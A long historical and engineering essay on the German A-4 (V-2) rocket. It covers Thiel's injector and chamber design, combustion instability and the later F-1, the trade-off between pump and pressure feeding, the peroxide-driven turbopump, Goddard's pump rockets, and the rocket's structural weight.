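Von Braun's team found its early chamber shapes by what Zak calls endless experimentation. In the A-3's engine, which produced 1.5 tonnes of thrust, a mushroom-shaped injector in the middle sprayed oxygen into streams of alcohol coming from around it. The chamber was long because designers believed the length gave the propellants time to mix.

Walter Thiel, a chemist, took over the engine work in the autumn of 1936. He concluded that poor combustion was wasting propellant and that lengthening the chamber was the wrong way to fix it. If the spray is fine and well mixed, extra length only adds wall to cool. He and his group shortened the chamber of the 1.5-tonne engine from about 1.8 metres to 0.3 and made it nearly spherical. A sphere has the smallest wall area for its volume, and a cylinder six times as long as it is wide needs about 50% more wall area to enclose the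 same volume.

Thiel also raised the chamber pressure. At a given flow, denser gas stays in the chamber longer, which helps it burn completely. Higher pressure also lets the nozzle turn more of the heat into motion. An ideal nozzle like the one in Perring's calculations converts about 42 per cent of the gas's heat when expanding it from 15 atmospheres to one. Starting from 10 atmospheres, it converts about 37 per cent, and the exhaust is some 6 per cent slower. However, the higher pressure made the chamber wall hotter and the pumps work harder.

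The army turned to Gustav Schlick of Dresden for the fuel spray. The company knew nothing about rockets but had made spray nozzles since 1902, for steam boilers among other things. According to V2 Rocket History's *A close-up look at the V2 rocket engine's fuel injector inserts*, the firm worked with Thiel's group on a swirl nozzle from 1937. Fuel enters a small cavity off-centre, spins, and leaves as a thin cone-shaped sheet that breaks into fine droplets. In a 1938 patent, Thiel and Dornberger claimed that these nozzles performed 30 per cent better than the older kind.

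V2 Rocket History questions the patent's 30 per cent figure because the engineers later removed many of the swirl nozzles from A-4 engines and detected little or no loss. This is good evidence that the A-4 had more swirl nozzles than it needed, but weaker evidence against the patent, because the patent compared swirl nozzles with cruder ones, not with fewer swirl nozzles.

The nozzles were small brass or copper-alloy inserts that screwed into the injector. A mechanic could swap one pattern for another without rebuilding anything, and the group could test single inserts with water at about domestic mains pressure. With little theory to narrow the choice, Thiel's group made progress through many cheap trials in engines of 1 to 1.5 tonnes' thrust. In these trials, the lower part of the injector passed 700 °C before the end of a burn. The inserts began to distort at about 600 °C, so the engineers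 drilled four tiny cooling holes in the face of each insert in that part.

### Why the small engine could not simply grow

The A-4 needed 25 tonnes of thrust, nearly seventeen times as much as that 1.5-tonne engine produced. At the same pressure, thrust is proportional to the area of the throat, so every dimension of the engine would have to grow about fourfold. If the injector holes grew fourfold too, the droplets might be up to four times as wide and take up to sixteen times as long to burn. But the gas would stay in the chamber only about four times as long, because the chamber's volume would grow about seventyfold and the flow seventeenfold. Even if the small engine burned all its fuel, much of the fuel would leave the larger one unburned.

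Using many small holes instead of fewer large ones keeps the droplets small, but a wide chamber can also develop combustion instability. When the pressure rises slightly on one side of the chamber, the denser, more turbulent gas there burns the spray faster, which releases more heat and raises the pressure further. The pressure pulse travels to the far wall, speeds up the burning there and comes back. It grows if the heat arrives while the pressure is high and weakens if the heat arrives while the pressure is low.

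Width matters because of that timing. Sound crosses a gas-filled chamber a metre wide in a little under a millisecond, and one a quarter as wide in a quarter of the time. In the narrow chamber the pressure swings back and forth too quickly for evaporating droplets to keep up. In the wide one, the swings are slow enough for the burning to respond to them. A strong pulse scours away the cool layer of gas that protects the walls and the injector, and the engine can burn through or break up in a fraction of a second. (There is also a slower kind of instability, in which a rise in chamber pressure holds back the incoming propellant, the fire weakens, the pressure drops and the propellant surges in again.)

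A finer spray can make the burning less steady. In one NASA experiment with a small oxygen-burning chamber, changing from a coarse spray to a fine one raised the average pressure, a sign of better burning, but also made the pressure swings considerably larger. Thiel's remedy for waste therefore carried a risk that engineers could not have found by calculating heat content, because that calculation assumes steady burning.

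### Eighteen cups

Thiel's group avoided the problem of designing a large injector by fitting several small ones to a single chamber. Their cup-shaped injector worked at 1.5 tonnes of thrust, and three on one chamber gave 4.5 tonnes. Eighteen would in principle give 27 tonnes, enough for the A-4. A 1939 drawing shows nineteen cups, but the main fuel valve later replaced the one in the middle. The finished head had twelve cups in an outer ring and six in an inner one, all tilted to aim their spray at the centre of the chamber.

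McCutcheon says the engine used so many cups for stability. Each cup mixed its share of the propellants in its own recess, as on the small engine, and the walls between the cups probably hindered pressure waves moving across the injector. Pöhlmann's film cooling also helped steady the engine, according to the sources that Breit and Winter cite.

A perforated brass rose, like the end of a watering can, sprayed oxygen into each cup from the top, and alcohol came in from the sides. On some trial engines, every cup had 68 screwed-in inserts, 1,224 in all. The production version had 44 inserts and 24 plain drilled holes per cup. In the outer ring, the inserts nearest the chamber wall passed less fuel than the rest, to keep the flame towards the middle.

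The injector head was awkward to manufacture. Savochkin, who modelled it from the original drawings, writes in *The eighteen pot injector head* that it had about 1,100 parts. He also points out that nothing sprayed from the large gaps between the cups, so the propellants entered the chamber unevenly mixed. The team wanted to use a single large injector instead, but could not perfect one before production had to begin.

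V2 Rocket History's *A4-V2 Rocket in detail* says the stopgap survived to the end of the war because of Thiel's death in the British air raid of August 1943 and the pressure to get the weapon into use. His death may explain why no replacement followed, but not why the army adopted the eighteen cups, since his group had settled the pattern of inserts by September 1941, almost two years before the raid.

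The same site's article on the inserts gives a more convincing reason. The engineers had expected their trials to teach them enough to design something simpler. But they judged an engine by its chamber pressure and jet speed, and their instruments were too coarse. They could tell 40 spray holes from 45, but not 70 from 75. Once an engine was burning fairly well, they could not tell from further tests which of its hundreds of inserts mattered, so a simpler design would have meant starting the trials again. Significant improvements came only after 1946, when more precise tests were possible.

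### The F-1, twenty years later

American engineers faced the problem of a single large injector again with the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket. It produced about 690 tonnes of thrust, nearly 28 times as much as the A-4's engine, from an injector only a metre across. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) collects the test records. In 20 of 44 early tests, between January 1959 and May 1960, combustion became unstable spontaneously, with pressure swings larger than the chamber pressure.

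By then engineers understood in outline what was happening, and they had high-speed instruments to record it. They still had to find the cure by firing engines. The programme ran about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in a special effort on stability that lasted from October 1962 to September 1966. It tried 14 patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are low walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. (McCutcheon speaks of 210 injector designs, but that is just 14 times 15. Oefelein and Yang list about thirty combinations that the engineers actually fired.)

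More than nine-tenths of the tests in the special effort were of one pattern and its variants, in which baffles about 7.6 cm high formed thirteen compartments. To check a design, the engineers set off a small explosive charge inside the running engine, which disturbed the pressure by about 100 per cent, and timed how quickly the burning steadied. Trials on a smaller engine had shown that larger fuel holes could help stability, whereas Thiel had made them smaller for efficiency. The F-1 that flew reached about 94 per cent of its theoretical performance. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang still considered records of full-scale firings the most reliable guide to designing such an engine.

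## Pumping the propellants

Fuel and oxygen have to enter the combustion chamber against its pressure, which was about 15 atmospheres in the A-4. A rocket can either push them out of strong tanks with gas or pump them out of light ones. The choice made little difference to a rocket the size of the A-1, but it changed the weight of the A-4 by about a tonne.

### The theorists' pumps

Tsiolkovskiy made the case for pumps in a 1926 paper in his *Collected Works* (1954). If a rocket burned its propellants where it stored them, as powder rockets do, the pressure might reach 5,000 atmospheres and the walls would weigh at least 30 times as much as the propellant. Even at 100 atmospheres, the rocket could carry only one and two-thirds times its own weight in propellant, but it needed four times its weight to circle the Earth. He therefore proposed storing the liquids without pressure and pumping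 them separately into the explosion tube.

He estimated the power needed for pumping at half a horsepower for a rocket that weighed one ton empty and burned half a kilogram a second at 100 atmospheres. That is about ten times too low. Pumping power is pressure multiplied by the volume pumped each second, so half a litre a second against 100 atmospheres takes about 5,000 watts, or nearly 7 horsepower.

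His low rate of burning made a bigger difference than this slip. Burning half a kilogram a second with an exhaust speed of 5,000 m/s produces enough thrust to support 250 kg, but his rocket weighed five tons with its propellant. He meant it to climb at a shallow slant and gather speed slowly. To lift it straight up with a thrust of twice its weight, the same ratio as the A-4, the pumps would need to deliver about 20 kg a second, which takes about 270 horsepower.

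In his 1927 design, a small petrol motor drove two piston pumps at 25 strokes a second. For a flow of 1 kg a second, the two cylinders together held 40 cubic centimetres, and with benzene as the fuel, the oxygen cylinder had to be about three times as large as the fuel cylinder. He expected the motor, pumps and pipes to weigh no more than 10 kg. Each stroke delivered one charge, whose explosion forced the valves shut until the pressure fell and they opened again.

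This specification was fuller than the one he gave for cooling, but it was for an engine that would have had 25 explosions a second, at peak pressures he put as high as 5,000 atmospheres. The pumps could have been made larger. At the same speed, the A-4's flow of 130 litres a second would have needed about five litres of cylinder capacity, as much as a lorry engine has. The motor to drive them was a greater obstacle. Tsiolkovskiy's editors thought he was assuming a motor weight of one kilogram per horsepower, and at that rate a motor for the A-4's pumps would have weighed nearly 600 kg. At high altitude it would also have needed oxygen from the rocket's supply.

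The other theorists also had pumps or feed systems in mind. Goddard's 1914 patents covered ways of feeding propellant, according to *History of Rocketry Chapter 3*, and Oberth's engine drawings in *Aerospace Engines A to Z* show labeled pumps.

### The weight of a pressurized tank

Picture a cylindrical tank of radius r and length L, holding liquid at pressure p, and imagine cutting it in half lengthwise. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2rL. The two cut edges of the wall, each of thickness t, hold them together with a force of σ × 2tL, where σ is the stress the metal can safely carry. The forces balance when

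t = pr / σ

The mass of the wall is its area, 2πrL, times its thickness, times the density of the metal, ρ. Since πr²L is the tank's volume, V, this comes to

M = 2ρpV / σ

Rounded ends need slightly less metal for the volume they enclose, so the formula serves for the whole tank.

The radius cancels out of the formula, so a long thin tank weighs the same as a short wide one of the same volume, and a large tank weighs as much per unit of volume as a small one. Tsiolkovskiy had reached a similar result for compressed air, saying that the vessel must weigh at least five times as much as the air it held. The formula gives 4.4 times for steel at a working stress of 300 million pascals, a fair assumption for a good welded steel of the period.

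The A-4's propellants filled about 8.7 cubic metres. Without pumps, the alcohol would have needed about 23 bar (a bar is almost exactly one atmosphere) to get through the cooling jacket, and the oxygen about 17.5, so 20 bar is a reasonable average. Steel tanks for that volume and pressure come to

2 × 7,850 × 2,000,000 × 8.7 / 300,000,000 ≈ 910 kg.

An aluminium-magnesium alloy weighs a third as much as steel but can carry only about a third of the stress, so a tank made from it would weigh nearly the same.

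The gas that pushes the liquid out adds more weight. When the propellant has gone, the tanks are full of gas at 20 bar, and more remains in the bottles it came from. If the gas is nitrogen, stored at 200 bar, the rocket needs about 230 kg of it in bottles with a volume of nearly one cubic metre. The bottles have about a ninth of the tanks' volume but ten times their pressure, so they would need about as much metal if made of the same steel. Seamless bottles can use stronger steel than large welded tanks, and at a stress of 500 million pascals they weigh about 610 kg.

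The formula gives 90 kg for the pump-fed rocket's tanks at 2 bar. The figure in the table is twice that, to allow for seams, fittings and the thicker sheet needed for welding. McCutcheon gives the whole engine's weight as 1,127 kg. The table's figure for the pumps, turbine and steam plant is an assumed half of that, which is probably too high.

| | Pressure-fed | Pump-fed |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant tanks | 910 kg | 180 kg |
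| Nitrogen | 230 kg | – |
| Nitrogen bottles | 610 kg | – |
| Pumps, turbine and steam plant | – | 560 kg |
| Liquids for making steam | – | 200 kg |
| Total | 1,750 kg | 940 kg |

Even on these assumptions, the pumps save about 800 kg. If the machinery weighed nearer 300 kg, they save more than a tonne, as much as the A-4's warhead weighed. The pump-fed rocket also uses up its 200 kg of steam-making liquids as it climbs, while the pressure-fed one still carries all its tanks, bottles and nitrogen when the engine stops. However, the pressure-fed rocket's thick tanks could have doubled as its outer shell, saving some weight.

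An extra tonne of empty weight would have cut the A-4's speed of 1,500 m/s by about 300 m/s and its range by about a third. A pressure-fed A-4 could have flown, but it would have been a much poorer weapon. Lowering the engine pressure from 15 atmospheres to 10 would hardly have helped. The tanks and bottles would have weighed a third less, but the exhaust would have been about 6 per cent slower, and the rocket would have recovered only about 40 of the lost 300 m/s. Making hot gas on board instead of carrying nitrogen would have eliminated most of the bottles, but the 910 kg of tanks would have remained.

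Pressure feed adds almost no weight to a small rocket, even though the formula makes tank weight proportional to volume, because metal has a minimum convenient thickness. A tank 30 cm wide, the diameter of the A-1, needs a 1 mm steel wall to hold 20 bar, and a builder would hardly have used anything thinner even without the pressure. At the A-4's width the wall has to be about 5 mm thick, while tanks at 2 bar would need only a tenth of that. Von Braun's smaller rockets, up to the A-5, all used nitrogen to push out their propellants.

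### How much power the pumps needed

The pump pressures that the Aircraft Engine Historical Society lists are 333 pounds per square inch for the alcohol and 254 for the oxygen, or 2.30 and 1.75 million pascals. Dividing each flow by the liquid's density gives its volume, and multiplying by the pressure gives the power:

alcohol: (58 / 860) × 2,300,000 ≈ 155,000 watts

oxygen: (72 / 1,140) × 1,750,000 ≈ 111,000 watts

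Together they come to 266,000 watts, or about 360 horsepower. McCutcheon gives 580 horsepower for the turbopump, so about 60 per cent of the turbine's work reached the liquids as pressure. The true share was a little lower, because the liquids already had some pressure when they entered the pumps. Churning, friction and leakage would account for the rest, so McCutcheon's figure is believable.

The A-4's exhaust carried about 260 million watts, roughly 600 times the turbine's output, so Tsiolkovskiy was right that pumping takes only a small part of a rocket's energy. The hard part was building a light machine that could produce several hundred horsepower, start within seconds, and run for a minute with liquid oxygen at one end.

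### Two firms with something to sell

In mid-1935, von Braun looked for a pump specialist and found Klein, Schanzlin & Becker of Frankenthal, which made centrifugal pumps for fire-fighting. In a centrifugal pump, a spinning wheel with curved blades, the impeller, throws liquid outwards. A widening passage around it, the diffuser, slows the liquid and turns its speed into pressure. The pump has no pistons, and its flow is steady.

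A rocket needs something close to a fire pump, which has to move a great deal of water at high pressure and be light enough to travel on a vehicle. The A-4's pumps moved enough liquid to fill a bathtub in little more than a second. The pressure from such a pump grows with the square of the speed at the wheel's rim. To bring alcohol to 23 atmospheres, the rim has to move at roughly 70 m/s. At 3,800 revolutions a minute, that requires a wheel about 35 cm across, which engineers could make with ordinary methods.

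*Klein Schanzlin & Becker centrifug-pump advert* describes one of the firm's belt-driven industrial pumps from early in the century. Its drawing appears to show passages for purging the pump and lubricating it continuously, and the A-4 later used both ideas. The fire pump remained the starting point for years. A drawing of October 1940 shows the high-pressure Oddesse fire-fighting pump adapted for the rocket, so the design was still not settled five years after the first approach.

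The method of driving the pumps came from Hellmuth Walter, an engineer in Kiel who was developing hydrogen peroxide as a power source for torpedoes and submarines. Peroxide needs neither air nor a spark to break down into steam and oxygen, so it can power an engine under water or above the atmosphere. Water mixed with the peroxide keeps the temperature down. Walter's steam reached about 385 °C, a temperature an uncooled turbine can withstand, while gas from burning alcohol in oxygen at full strength would have destroyed the blades.

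*Heinz Muller Bmw and Bell Aerospace* gives the strength of the peroxide as 80 per cent, while McCutcheon gives 85. The sources also differ on whether the Germans used sodium, potassium or calcium permanganate to decompose it. They may well have used more than one strength of peroxide and more than one permanganate.

### From peroxide to pressure

The A-4 carried 175 kg of peroxide and 22 kg of permanganate solution, according to *A4/V2 Design & Tech Data*. Compressed gas at 32 bar pushed both into the steam generator, so the rocket used pressure feed for the liquids that drove its pumps. The peroxide took up only 130 litres, and a steel tank for that volume and pressure weighs a little over 20 kg by the formula above.

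Inside the generator, baffles and spirals mixed the two liquids. The steam left through a steel pipe wrapped in asbestos and reached the turbine through three cast-iron nozzles. The nozzles turned the steam's pressure into speed, and the jets struck two rows of blades in succession, the second row using motion left over from the first. The used steam went overboard and added almost no thrust. Running the pumps therefore took extra liquid equal to about 2 per cent of the main propellant load.

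The turbine sat between the two pumps. The alcohol pump slid onto grooves in the turbine shaft, and a flexible coupling joined the oxygen pump to the other end. Two valves of different sizes controlled the peroxide. The pumps supplied enough propellant for the engine's full 25 tons of thrust when both valves were open, and enough for the 8 tons the A-4 used just before cut-off when only the smaller one was open.

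Before the pumps started, propellants fed by gravity produced about 3 tons of thrust. The launch crew had about three seconds to check whether the flame looked right.

### What neither firm could supply

Klein, Schanzlin & Becker knew how to pump water, and Walter knew how to make steam. McCutcheon says that once the two firms had delivered their first equipment, the engineers at Peenemünde had to make the parts work together. Most of the new problems came from putting steam, alcohol and liquid oxygen into one machine.

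The turbine ran at 385 °C and the oxygen beside it was at −183 °C. A 10 cm piece of steel changes length by about 0.7 mm over that range, more than the usual gap between an impeller and its housing. The housing and shaft also warped because they heated and cooled unevenly. The flexible coupling let the oxygen pump shift slightly without bending the shaft.

Seals on the shaft had to keep alcohol, oxygen and steam apart while the shaft turned more than 60 times a second. The turbine sat between the two pumps, so alcohol and oxygen could not leak directly into each other. This was only a partial safeguard, because the steam, which came from peroxide, contained free oxygen and was hot enough to ignite alcohol vapour. The designers accepted that the seals would leak and gave each pump a drain that carried the leakage out of the rocket.

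Lubricating the bearings was another problem. Oil and grease, the usual lubricants, can explode in contact with liquid oxygen under pressure. Even a fingerprint on a metal surface could set off an explosion, so the team had to specially clean everything that touched the oxygen and use new kinds of gasket. They gradually developed bearings that the pumped liquids could lubricate. The alcohol pump used ball bearings, while the oxygen pump used plain bearings, in which the shaft turns inside a close-fitting sleeve on a film of liquid oxygen, a very thin lubricant.

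Cavitation was a greater problem in rocket pumps than in fire pumps. Liquid speeds up as it enters an impeller, and its pressure drops. If the pressure falls below the point at which the liquid boils, vapour bubbles form and the flow becomes uneven. Cold water can stand a large drop because it is far from boiling, but liquid oxygen in a vented tank is already at its boiling point. Moving it into the pump at 5 m/s lowers its pressure by about 0.14 bar, and the blades lower it further, so it needs extra pressure to stay liquid. Even the light tanks of a pump-fed rocket therefore have to hold a little pressure. In the A-4, bubbles made the engine run unevenly until the engineers controlled the tank pressure and altered the width of the passages through the impellers and diffusers.

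Bubbles or an empty tank can also leave a pump without enough liquid to push against, and the turbine, still receiving steam, then speeds up. The stress in a spinning wheel grows with the square of its speed, so it is 73 per cent higher at 5,000 revolutions a minute than at 3,800. McCutcheon gives the turbine's normal range as 3,800 to 4,900, and a sensor on the alcohol pump shut the engine down at 5,000, which left a narrow margin.

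One turbine drove both pumps, so the engine could not correct the mixture by speeding up one of them. No two pump castings were exactly alike, and small differences between them changed the proportions of alcohol and oxygen. The engineers therefore fitted each pump with a choke ring, a collar that narrows the outlet, sized for that pump. If the oxygen flow had been 3 per cent too low, about 150 kg of oxygen would have been left as dead weight when the alcohol ran out.

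The steam plant needed valves to start, run and stop it, but those on the market were too heavy or could not withstand the liquids or the pressure, so Peenemünde set up a laboratory just for valves. BMW's work on engines that burned nitric acid shows the difficulties in more detail. Singelmann and Mueller found that the seat of one small needle valve could be no more than 0.25 mm wide, because at 0.38 mm it often leaked. Sweat from a worker's hand could ruin a seal. BMW tried steel bellows to keep the acid in, but only one company in Germany could make them well enough, because a speck of slag in the metal started a crack. Even bellows that passed inspection often failed in use, so BMW switched to a packing of stacked plastic rings, which lasted 500 openings and closings.

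Their abstract describes rocket engine development as slow and very expensive, and lists pumps, seals and what is evidently cavitation among the problems that took painstaking work. BMW began in 1939, four years after von Braun first approached the pump makers, and worked with different propellants. It still ran into the same group of problems, which suggests they were inherent in the task rather than peculiar to Peenemünde.

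V2 Rocket History says the turbopump took seven years to develop, counting from the first enquiries in 1935 to the first successful flight in 1942. That period includes years when the rest of the rocket was unfinished, so seven years is an upper limit on how long the pump needed.

### Goddard's pumps at Roswell

Goddard worked on the same problem in New Mexico without the Germans' results. By the summer of 1938 he had flown pressure-fed rockets and believed that rockets could not reach very high altitudes without pumps, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Chronology*. That autumn he ran about twenty tests on five models of small centrifugal pump.

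Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Researches*, an annotated album of photographs mostly by Goddard's wife, Esther, covers what he did next. In January 1939 he began the P series, in which turbines drove the pumps. The first four tests convinced him that he needed a better source of gas for the turbines. He built a small chamber that burned a little gasoline in a flow of liquid oxygen, turning the oxygen into warm gas. His turbines could then run on the rocket's own propellants, without peroxide, permanganate or the tanks to hold them. Later large engines, including the F-1, also drove their pumps by burning the main propellants, but with excess fuel instead of excess oxygen.

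From November 1939 Goddard put the pumps into rockets nearly 7 metres long and 46 cm across. They weighed 86 to 109 kg empty and carried about 115 kg of gasoline and liquid oxygen. In one test on the stand, the engine produced a steady thrust of 760 pounds (345 kg) for 40 seconds. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Goddard P-C* lists a later 34-second run with an average thrust of at least 374 kg. The run used 101 kg of propellant, or 3 kg a second, a little less than a fortieth of the A-4's flow. The exhaust velocity was only about 1,240 m/s.

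Two of the nine attempts resulted in flights. *The Goddard Rocket Film Reels* (Goddard and Goddard, 1941) dates them to 9 August 1940 and 8 May 1941. The first rocket rose 300 feet (about 90 metres) at 10 to 15 miles an hour. The second reached 250 feet according to *Goddard P-C*, or around 200 according to Clark University, and then tipped over.

Still, Goddard's flight of August 1940 came more than two years before the A-4's. *A4/V2 Design & Tech Data* calls the A-4's engine the first to move large volumes of propellant successfully with turbine-driven pumps, a claim that is true only because it specifies "large" volumes. Goddard had gone from testing pumps to flying them in under two years.

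The low speed of the first flight suggests that the pumps and engine, which had worked well together on the stand, did not do so that day. A loaded rocket weighed about 220 kg. With the 345 kg of thrust that the engine had given on the stand, it should have been moving at about 70 miles an hour by the time it reached 300 feet. It was doing only 15, so its thrust must have been barely 3 per cent greater than its weight.

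Clark University blames Goddard's dislike of working with other scientists and his habit of changing several things at once between tests. His tests in these rockets came 28 days apart on average. Such long gaps encourage trying several improvements together, which makes it impossible to tell which one made the result better or worse. He also had to build the pumps, turbine, gas generator and rocket with a small team, while von Braun could start from a fire pump and a torpedo drive that others had already made work.

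The last test took place on 10 October 1941. By then Goddard had begun contract work for the US Navy and the Army Air Forces, and his own development of high-altitude rockets ended with that test.

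## Building a structure that was light and strong enough

Tanks, engine, pumps and shell made up 43 to 49 per cent of the lift-off weight of the rockets in which Goddard flew his pumps, against about 22 per cent in the A-4. This share, the structural mass fraction, limits the mass ratio a rocket can reach. If ε is the structural mass fraction and λ is the payload's share of the lift-off mass, then

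m₀ / m₁ = 1 / (ε + λ)

With a structural fraction (ε) of 0.22 and a payload fraction of 0.08, the A-4 has a mass ratio of 1 / (0.22 + 0.08), or 3.3. Even with no payload, the mass ratio cannot exceed 1/ε, which is about 4.5 for the A-4's structural fraction and a little over 2 for Goddard's.

### What the theorists assumed

Structure and payload together made up 20 per cent of the lift-off weight in Tsiolkovskiy's 1926 rocket, compared with 30 per cent in the A-4. His argument for thin tanks made the lower figure plausible but included no method for achieving it.

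Goddard's 1919 calculation required far more extreme proportions, since only one of his rocket's 438 pounds was to escape the Earth. That left almost no weight for a casing that stayed attached to the end. He assumed that the rocket would shed its casing as the powder burned and allowed for the discarded metal by using a lower, "effective" exhaust velocity. Oberth's 1923 design shed weight in larger pieces, with an alcohol stage that dropped away from a hydrogen stage above it. By 1936 Goddard was also arguing, in a paper reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, that liquid propellants could burn at moderate pressure, so the rocket did not need the heavy chamber that a series of explosions would require.

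Early German rockets were much heavier than any of this implied. Schulze lists the A-5 at 1,200 pounds empty and 1,800 pounds at launch, which would give a structural mass fraction of two-thirds. The true figure was probably nearer 57 per cent, because an engine with 1.5 tonnes of thrust burns about 350 kg of propellant in 45 seconds, and Schulze's weights allow for only 270 kg. The A-5 also carried parachutes so that the team could reuse it. Even so, the A-4's designers had to cut the fraction by more than half.

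### Where the A-4's weight went

ww2data's *German Explosive Ordnance* (2019) reproduces a list of weights from a translated German manual. The table groups some of the smaller items.

| Part of the A-4 | Mass |
|---|---|
| Warhead (750 kg of explosive in a 250 kg case) | 1,000 kg |
| Control compartment, with instruments and batteries | 450 kg |
| Shell of the midsection | 418 kg |
| Oxygen tank | 121 kg |
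| Alcohol tank | 76 kg |
| Rings, firewall, cables and other midsection parts | 127 kg |
| Combustion chamber and nozzle | 422 kg |
| Pumps and turbine | 159 kg |
| Steam plant, nitrogen bottles and heat exchanger | 155 kg |
| Thrust frame and other engine parts | 195 kg |
| Tail, with fins and steering motors | 750 kg |
| Other parts | 105 kg |

These add up to nearly 4,000 kg, about 200 kg more than the usual figure of 3,780 kg for the empty rocket. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) supports the higher weight. It gives the rockets that the US Army assembled after the war a launch weight of 28,413 pounds, including 19,575 pounds of propellant, which leaves 8,838 pounds (4,009 kg). The lower figure may be a design weight that the production rockets exceeded. The difference matters little here, because even the heavier rocket has a structural mass fraction of only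 23 per cent.

The two tanks together weighed less than 200 kg but held about 8,700 kg of liquid. The tail weighed nearly four times as much as the tanks. The pumps, turbine and steam plant, with their nitrogen bottles and heat exchanger, weighed about 310 kg, which confirms that pumping the propellants saved about a tonne compared with pressurizing the tanks.

Perring compared the A-4 with a fast bomber and with the V-1, the small pilotless jet aircraft that Germany also fired at London. Structure, excluding engines and equipment, made up 29 per cent of the bomber's weight, 25 per cent of the V-1's and 13 per cent of the A-4's. The bomber's engines made up another 24 per cent of its weight, and the A-4's power plant 8 per cent. But the rocket needed 69 per cent of its weight for propellant, so its payload was only 8 per cent, against 46 per cent for the V-1.

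The improvement over the A-5 came partly from pumps and partly from size, because a gyroscope or a radio weighs the same in a large rocket as in a small one. Douglas Aircraft Company's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), a study for the US Army Air Forces, explains why size helps only up to a point. If engineers double every dimension of a rocket, its weight grows eightfold, but the cross-section of the metal supporting it grows only fourfold. The stress doubles, so the metal has to be more than twice as thick.

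The study estimated that the A-4's tanks and fuselage made up 5 per cent of its weight, close to the 6 per cent calculated from the manual's midsection figures. In a rocket twice as long and twice as wide, with the same acceleration, these parts would need another 5 per cent of the weight. The engineers concluded that only slow technical progress, not greater size, would improve on the A-4's weight proportions.

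### The price of an extra 500 kg

If the A-4's structure had weighed 500 kg more, with the same propellant, its ideal speed would have fallen by

2,000 × [ln(12,500 / 3,780) − ln(13,000 / 4,280)] ≈ 170 m/s.

Nearly all of this would have been subtracted from the cut-off speed of 1,500 m/s, reducing the range by about a fifth, from 190 km to 150 km. For small changes in mass, each extra 10 kg reduced the speed by about 4 m/s and the range by about 1 km.

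The designers could also offset extra weight by carrying less explosive. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of a British official history, the original plan called for a ton of explosive. The final warhead weighed just under a ton, including about 750 kg of explosive. If the case weighed the same in both versions, the change saved about 250 kg and added more than 20 km of range.

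A rocket meant for orbit had no such latitude. Circling the Earth just above the air takes about 7,800 m/s, and gravity and air resistance might cost another 1,500 m/s on the way up. With the A-4's exhaust velocity, a single stage would need a mass ratio of

e^(9,300 / 2,000) ≈ 105.

Structure and payload together would have to stay below 1 per cent of the lift-off mass, but the A-4's tanks alone made up about 1.5 per cent of its lift-off mass.

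The Douglas engineers expected to build an alcohol-oxygen rocket with a structural mass fraction of 16 per cent and a specific impulse of 220 seconds, slightly better than the A-4's. Even without a payload, a single stage could reach an ideal speed of only about 4,000 m/s, less than half of what it needed for orbit. They therefore proposed four stages, each dropped when empty. Each stage had a mass ratio of about 2.5, lower than the A-4's. The whole rocket would have weighed 106 tonnes and put 227 kg into orbit.

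Structural weight was a far harder limit for the theorists, who wanted to leave the Earth, than for the builders of an army weapon with a range of 200 or 300 km. If the A-4's structure had weighed 50% more, about 1.5 extra tonnes, the rocket would have been a bad weapon but would still have had about half its range. An orbital rocket with a similar excess would have fallen back to Earth.

### A steel fuselage around aluminium tanks

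The A-4's shell resembled an aircraft fuselage, with lengthwise stringers and ring-shaped formers under a mild steel skin about 0.6 mm thick. Perring found that the designers had varied the shell's strength by changing the thickness and spacing of the stringers. Heavy frames at the joints let crews take the rocket apart for transport, and a framework of steel tubes around the engine compartment carried the thrust into the shell.

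The load on the shell grew as the tanks emptied. By cut-off, thinner air had raised the thrust to about 29 tonnes, while the rocket's weight had fallen to about 4 tonnes. Each part then pressed on the structure below it with about seven times its own weight, so the warhead alone exerted a force of 7 tonnes. Perring estimated eight times, but he assumed an empty weight of 6,000 to 7,000 pounds, which is too low.

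The aluminium-magnesium tanks were separate from this shell and sat inside it, so the rocket had two walls where one might have been enough. Gollin describes a lighter arrangement in Wasserfall, a later anti-aircraft rocket by the same team, in which the tanks formed part of the outer skin. Wasserfall was still not lighter overall. Its structural mass fraction was roughly 40 per cent, because its tanks had to withstand the pressure that fed its engine and it needed wings for sharp turns.

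One great advantage of the A-4's separate steel shell was that it kept the heat of flight away from the aluminium. Air that comes to rest against a rocket moving at 1,500 m/s heats up to about 1,100 °C. The skin stays cooler because it takes time to warm up and also radiates heat. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so steel at 650 °C radiates nearly seven times as much heat as steel at 300 °C.

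The Peenemünde engineers measured the skin temperature in two ways. They put thermocouples in the surface of rubber-like models in a wind tunnel and found that it did not exceed 600 °C. In flight, they set small discs of metals with known melting points into the skin, and a radio signal indicated when each disc melted. The temperature did not exceed 650 °C anywhere. Perring's examination of wreckage in Britain gave the same limit. Von Braun warned that wreckage could be misleading, because a loose fragment heats up on both sides, but this problem did not affect the discs. An aluminium skin would have been close to melting at such temperatures.

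Heating and cooling also changed the sizes of the parts. A 3-metre length of steel grows by about 2 cm when it warms from 20 °C to 600 °C, while an aluminium tank of the same length shrinks by more than 1 cm when it is full of liquid oxygen. The designers let the oxygen tank slide lengthwise in guides and carried its weight through small struts to one strong ring. If they had fixed the tank at both ends, the difference in length would have torn it or buckled the shell.

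### Loads that the calculations left out

The structure appears in the rocket equation only as a mass, but a builder also needs to know the forces on it, including those that arise when something else goes wrong. On 16 August 1942 the third A-4 lost electrical power, and its engine stopped after 45 seconds at a height of 11.7 km and a speed of 651 m/s. The manual gives almost the same time, height and speed for the greatest air pressure during the climb. About two tonnes of propellant must have remained, and it would have surged forwards when the thrust ended and the air began to slow the shell. Schulze records that the remaining propellant destroyed the ends of the tanks. The rocket exploded, burned and tumbled, and its nose and tail fins broke off.

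The descent put more strain on the shell than a normal climb did. The pressure that moving air exerts is roughly half its density times the square of its speed. During the climb, at 12 km and 650 m/s, this was about 66,000 pascals. Near the ground, the air is four times as dense and the A-4 was falling at about 800 m/s, so the pressure was about 390,000 pascals, nearly six times as high. The steel skin was also hottest during the descent, which weakened it.

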